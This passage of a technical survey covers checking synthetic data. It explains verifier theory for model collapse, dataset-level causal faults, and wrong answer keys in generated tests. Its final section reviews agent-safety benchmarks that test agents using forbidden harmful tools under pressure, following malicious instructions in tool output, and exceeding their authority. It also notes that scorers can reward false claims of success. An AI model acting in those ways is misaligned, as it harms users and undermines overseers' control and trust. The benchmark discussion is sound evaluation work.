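*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) uses "model collapse" more broadly, for any case in which a model trained on synthetic data does worse than the model that generated the data. It shows that selecting data with a verifier can prevent this, even if the verifier is imperfect.

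Their theory concerns questions with two possible answers. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a share φ of the correct answers and ψ of the wrong ones, so φ is one minus the false-reject rate and ψ is the false-accept rate. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the kept data when

(1 − p)φ > pψ, or p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues call the right-hand side of the second inequality p\*. With unlimited data and under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the trained model becomes perfect if p is below p\* and learns exactly the wrong answers if p is above p\*. For a verifier that accepts 12% of bad records and rejects 6% of good ones, p\* is about 0.89, so the model would still become perfect with up to about 89% of the generator's answers wrong. Without a verifier, p\* is 0.5. Real training sets are finite, so the change is more gradual.

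The researchers tested this on a small model that calculates eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. The generator, trained on 200,000 examples, came within 1% of the right answer about 20% of the time. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the generator. When a perfect verifier kept only answers within 1%, accuracy nearly doubled.

The new model also outperformed its generator with a much weaker verifier, starting at a p\* of about 0.65. This corresponds to a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 54% of the wrong ones. About two-thirds of the answers it kept would still have been more than 1% off. Under the theory, the verifier would have to be stricter, but the theory assumes that every wrong answer is completely wrong, and many of these were presumably near misses.

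A stronger model was not a better selector in another experiment. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, and then had it summarize all the articles. They trained new models on the summaries chosen by three methods:

- Choosing the summaries closest to the human ones worked best. The best eighth gave a better model than training on the human summaries of every article.
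- Letting Llama-2 choose the summaries to which it gave the highest probability produced a model better than the generator.
- Letting Llama-3 choose in the same way was about as good as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself.

Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 chose examples that were easy to learn from, while Llama-3's choices had less to do with the quality of Llama-2's writing. Both models only measured how probable the text was, not whether a summary was accurate, so the result may not apply to an LLM verifier that reads a summary and looks for errors. The result does show that a model's skill at a task is a poor guide to its value as a filter, which Feng and colleagues also stress in their conference slides.

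### What happens after many rounds

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to repeated rounds of generating, filtering and retraining. Their verifier accepts records that are close enough to its own estimate of the truth, which may be biased. They prove for linear regression, a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining draws the generator towards the verifier's estimate rather than the truth.

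Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the generator starts at 6 and the verifier believes that it is 11. If each round closes half the gap between the generator and the verifier, the estimates are:

| Round | Generator's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Many | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The verifier helps a lot at first, but after the second round it makes the generator worse. A stricter verifier with the same bias would reach 11 sooner. So a successful first round is not a good reason to expect further gains, and a developer needs real data to notice when the improvement stops.

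Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that draws handwritten digits. The model was first trained on 500 real images, then retrained 40 times on the best 10% of its own output, as judged by another model. With a strong judge trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off slightly below that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker judges, quality levelled off earlier or declined, and without a judge it fell sharply. The strong judge had seen far more real images than the generator, so filtering passed on information that the generator lacked.

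### Faults that no single record shows

All these verifiers examine one record at a time, but a dataset can be wrong even if every record in it is fine. Imagine a set of restaurant bookings in which every party of more than six comes on a Saturday. Each booking is sensible and should pass both format and content checks, but a model trained on the set could learn that large parties never come on a Tuesday.

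Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) study faults of this kind in *CasualSynth* (the system itself is spelled CausalSynth). They point out that an LLM tends to replace unusual but valid combinations with stereotypes. For example, if a record should describe someone with a high income and low spending, the LLM may describe high spending instead. The record is still believable, but if this happens often, the dataset exaggerates the link between income and spending.

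Detecting this requires statistics on the whole dataset. One useful property to test is conditional independence. If a fire can set off an alarm only by producing smoke, then once we know whether there is smoke, knowing whether there is a fire doesn't help predict the alarm. A test at the usual 5% level should find a link between fire and alarm, after accounting for smoke, in about 5% of cases by chance. If it finds one much more often, the generator has probably introduced a false relationship.

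The researchers ran such tests on data modelled on ALARM, a network of 37 variables used to monitor patients in intensive care. On data from four ordinary generators, the tests showed false links in 18% to 42% of cases. The best of the four generators was an LLM trained to write table rows.

CausalSynth avoids the problem by having a program, rather than the LLM, draw the values for each record from an explicit causal model. The LLM then turns the values into text, such as a clinical note, and a checker extracts them from the text and compares them with the originals. The false-link rate was about 5%, but Cheng and colleagues measured it on the program's values before the LLM had written anything, so this result was almost guaranteed. The method also depends on having the right causal model. When the researchers estimated the model from data, the false-link rate on ALARM rose to 6–9%.

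Discarding failed records can distort a dataset even if the verifier never rejects a correct text. On the first attempt, Llama-3.1-70B produced a text that matched the required values for 82% of typical records but only 18% of unusual ones. At these rates, if 10% of the planned records are unusual, only 2.4% of the records that pass will be.

Retrying failed records with the same planned values keeps more of the unusual ones in the dataset. CausalSynth shows the LLM which values it got wrong and allows up to ten attempts. This raised the success rates to 99% for typical records and 88% for unusual ones, so unusual records would make up 9% of the dataset instead of 2.4%. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B, still failed on 42% of the unusual records after ten attempts. CausalSynth logs these failures, so a developer can see which combinations of values are missing and give more weight to the similar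 records that remain.

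## What changes when the generated data are used to test models?

A training set can tolerate some bad records. Guha and colleagues gained nothing by removing wrong answers from theirs, and random errors in rewards mostly slowed learning. In a test, every item counts towards the score, so a wrong answer key or an impossible task changes the result directly. Such faults are also harder to notice, because developers can discover a bad training set by testing a model trained on it, but they rarely have a second, better test to check the first against.

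### A wrong answer key

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 5% of them have wrong answer keys. A model that is right on 98% of the 950 sound items earns 931 points on them. It usually answers the other 50 correctly too, but those answers don't match the key and count as mistakes. Its score is about 93.1%, so its error rate appears to be 6.9% instead of 2%. About 49 of its 69 recorded mistakes are correct answers.

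A weaker model can even come out ahead. Suppose it is right on only 96% of the sound items, but resembles the generator and repeats its mistake on 30 of the 50 faulty ones:

| | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Points on 950 sound items | 931 | 912 |
| Points on 50 items with wrong keys | 0 | 30 |
| Score | 93.1% | 94.2% |

In general, if a share w of the items have wrong keys, and a model is right on a share s of the sound items and matches the key on a share m of the faulty ones, its score is

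(1 − w)s + wm.

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a two-point lead on the correctly keyed items disappears when the weaker model matches the wrong keys 38 percentage points more often. For a difference that large, the weaker model would probably have to be closely related to the generator. If all the models match the wrong keys equally often, their order stays the same and the gaps between them shrink by only 5%.

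Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 questions have wrong keys. A model that is right 80% of the time would have about 240 recorded mistakes, of which about 40, or 17%, would be correct answers. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the share would be about 71%.

If the scoring is sound, every model loses the same point on an impossible task. But if the scoring program accepts false reports of success, a model that falsely claims success scores higher than one that truthfully reports that the task can't be done. Running trivial strategies on each task, as NFTBench does, catches the crudest of these scoring errors.

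### Errors that got past the verifier

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, describe CHASE, a method for building difficult tests. It divides the writing of each problem into small steps and has other models check each step. They used it with models from 2024 to make three test sets and reviewed 100 items from each by hand. They found 6 errors in the questions about documents, 3 in the programming problems and 7 in the school mathematics problems. When they simply prompted a model to make existing mathematics problems harder, 34 out of 100 were faulty. The method helps, but the remaining error rates are close to the 5% in the example above.

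Patel and colleagues publish two cases in which the generator made a mistake and the verifier missed it. In the first, the question is which new semiconductor materials are being explored for processors and which startups have recently raised money to develop them. The answer key names gallium nitride and molybdenum disulfide, but one of the generated documents also discusses graphene. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to check each document for relevant points missing from the key, and it missed graphene. A model that reads carefully and includes graphene could therefore lose credit, because the scoring penalizes answers for points outside the key.

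A softer score, which requires only that an answer contain everything in the key, avoids this problem. It also moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet from eighth of 15 models to fifth, with 49.0% instead of 36.1%. Many of the extra items in its answers were probably irrelevant, but some may have been correct.

In the second case, three people have 120 crabs after a donation and hold a crab feast, then invite five more friends to enjoy "the remaining crabs". The task is to take each person's share after the donation, multiply it by 3, and give the number of crabs there were for the friends. The answer key gives 120. Patel and colleagues point out that the worked answer divides the crabs among three people and ignores the five friends. The story also makes little sense, since the three had planned to share all the crabs at the first feast. A problem was kept only if two verifiers, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-70B,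 both reached the generator's answer. The verifiers may have followed the last instruction literally, since 40 × 3 is 120, without detecting that the story was inconsistent.

Selecting difficult problems can also raise the share of faulty ones. To make the mathematics test harder, Patel and colleagues randomly discarded about three-quarters of the problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidates have wrong answer keys, and the model solves 80% of the 970 sound problems but never matches a wrong key. Discarding three-quarters of the 776 solved problems leaves 418 problems, including all 30 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 7%. The real effect was probably smaller, because GPT-4o-mini had also written the problems and may have repeated some of its own wrong answers.

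### Keeping only questions that a second model answers as expected

The opposite approach is to discard any question that a second model answers differently from the model that wrote it. *VietMed-MCQ* (Huynh, Dao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a multiple-choice test on Vietnamese traditional medicine. Llama-3.1-70B read textbook passages and wrote questions with four options, an answer and a supporting quotation. Qwen2.5-32B then received the passage and the question, but not the answer. A question stayed only if Qwen chose the same option as Llama and a program found the quotation in the passage. These two checks removed 269 of 3,459 questions.

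Some of those 269 may have been good questions that Qwen found too hard. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sound questions are hard, and the verifier correctly answers 70% of the hard ones and 98% of the rest. The filter then keeps 140 hard questions and 784 others, so the hard share falls from 20% to about 15%. The 60 hard questions it removes are also those most likely to show that a new model is better than the verifier.

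Giving Qwen the passage should have limited this loss, because a question that is hard to answer from memory can be easy with the passage available. The tested models didn't get the passage, and the best of them, Qwen2.5-32B itself, scored only 64.6%. The filter would mainly remove questions that are difficult even with the passage, such as those that require careful inference. The dataset's difficulty labels can't show whether this happened, because Huynh and colleagues adjusted them by hand to reach a chosen distribution.

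Agreement can also preserve a wrong answer if both models misread a passage in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. The quotation check doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the words are in the passage. For example, one published question asks how thickly to mix cereal for a baby who is just starting solid food. The key is "moderately thin", and the quotation says not to mix it too thick, which rules out one option but not "too thin". Both models could have chosen this sensible answer from general knowledge, and they could choose a plausible but wrong answer in the same way.

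A medical expert and four students reviewed 500 of the kept questions. They accepted 471 as they were, wanted minor changes to 21 and flagged 8 for possible serious problems. This is reassuring about the kept questions, but acceptance required only three of five votes, so the students could outvote the expert. The reviewers saw none of the 269 discarded questions.

The filter, a larger Qwen model, may also have favored other Qwen models, because it removed every question on which its answer differed from the answer key. Qwen2.5-7B beat the better of two models specialized in Vietnamese by almost 7 points. Huynh and colleagues plausibly attribute this lead to the overlap between Chinese and Vietnamese traditional medicine. The filter probably explains only a small part of the lead, since it removed so few questions.

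Checking questions one at a time also missed that the correct option was B in 50.3% of them. A model that always answered B would have scored almost as well as the Vietnamese model Vistral-7B, which scored 54.8%. Huynh and colleagues solved this by shuffling the options before each test.

Patel and colleagues suggest a way to lose fewer hard questions. Several models that won't be tested on the problems first solve each one. The developer keeps a problem if at least two of these models match the answer key and the rest don't agree on another answer. The developer discards it if most of them agree on another answer. If they all give different answers and none matches the key, a person reviews the problem. This should send some of the hardest problems to a person instead of discarding them, but a problem with a correct key is still discarded if most of the models make the same mistake.

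### Generated safety tests

Three recent tests of agent safety combine programs, LLMs and people. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent under pressure will use a harmful tool that its instructions forbid. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether office and customer-service agents make the right tool calls, including when a tool returns errors or malicious instructions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within their authority when a simulated user pushes them to exceed it.

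| | PropensityBench | GuardianAgentBench | ForesightSafety-SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 979 | 580 | 1,072, including 112 written by people |
| Programs check | Structure, and whether the agent can call the safe tool | Structure | Fixed quality rules |
| LLM checks | After each of five steps | After each step | Scores for each candidate |
| Human review | Every scenario, by a pool of 54 people | Every scenario, by at least two people, over three rounds | 160 of the 960 generated scenarios, by two people |
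| Verifier | From the same group of models as the generator | Same model as the generator | Different company's model |

PropensityBench has the strongest program check. Each scenario gives the agent some information at the start and tools that reveal more. A program lists what the agent knows at the start, then keeps adding what the usable tools would reveal until nothing new appears. For example, if the safe tool needs a server's ID and no sequence of calls reveals it, the scenario fails the check.

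Sehwag and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the scenario is solvable, but it only shows that the agent can make a correct call to the safe tool. During the test, that tool always returns an error, so the agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. A task that the agent can't complete safely would be a fault in most tests, but it doesn't harm the score here because the score counts only whether the agent uses the forbidden tool.

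The human reviewers answered ten questions about each scenario, such as whether the job could exist in that workplace and whether the harmful tool could cause the stated consequences. Sehwag and colleagues then removed the scenarios that reviewers flagged as incoherent, all of which had already passed the checks by the programs and the LLM judge.

Naik and colleagues give more detail about what people caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios and checked their meaning, while scripts checked their structure. If a part failed, the pipeline generated it again with feedback until it passed. Three agents then attempted each scenario, and at least two people reviewed their runs along with the prompt, the simulated tools and the expected sequence of calls. The reviewers still found:

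- ambiguous prompts;
- wrong expected sequences of calls;
- unrealistic tool responses; and
- badly made adversarial changes, such as a flawed simulated error.

Without human review, errors in the expected sequences would have affected the scores, because those sequences serve as the answer key. Naik and colleagues used the reviewers' comments to improve the generator's prompts rather than to fix individual scenarios, and kept only scenarios that both reviewers approved. They also removed scenarios with several equally good solutions, because these made the scoring inconsistent. Removing them makes the answer key more reliable but the test less informative about ordinary requests, which often have more than one good solution.

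For ForesightSafety-SAGE, GPT-5.4 wrote 100 candidate scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, and Claude Opus 4.7 helped select the best 60. Two people then rated ten scenarios of each kind for realism, the quality of the tools and whether the scenario matched its risk label. Of the 320 ratings, 307 (95.9%) passed, meaning that all three scores were at least 3 out of 5. The raters noted problems in 13 scenarios, most often an unclear role or task, or a mismatch with the risk label. Less often, the tools didn't suit the task, or the pressure or consequences were implausible.

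An unclear role is a serious fault in a test of whether an agent stays within its authority. If a scenario doesn't say whether the agent may approve a software release, the test may mark a reasonable approval as unsafe.

The 95.9% is weaker evidence than it looks. The two reviewers disagreed on 13 of the 160 scenarios and gave only 13 failing ratings in total, so they never failed the same scenario, and Cohen's kappa is zero or slightly below. The share of bad scenarios would therefore be 8% if one failing rating is enough, but 0% if both reviewers must agree. Jia and colleagues also picked the scenarios by their order after filtering rather than at random, which would favor the best ones if that order reflected their quality scores.

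Even a sound scenario can produce a wrong score if the judge mislabels the run. Two people labeled each of 160 runs as safe or unsafe, and agreed on 128. GPT-5.4, the main judge, matched them on 109 of those (85.2%). Some results depended heavily on the choice of judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, agents did relatively well at accepting corrections and leaving a clear record of their actions. Llama 4 Maverick labeled about 85% of the runs in each of those two categories unsafe, the highest rates among the 16 categories.
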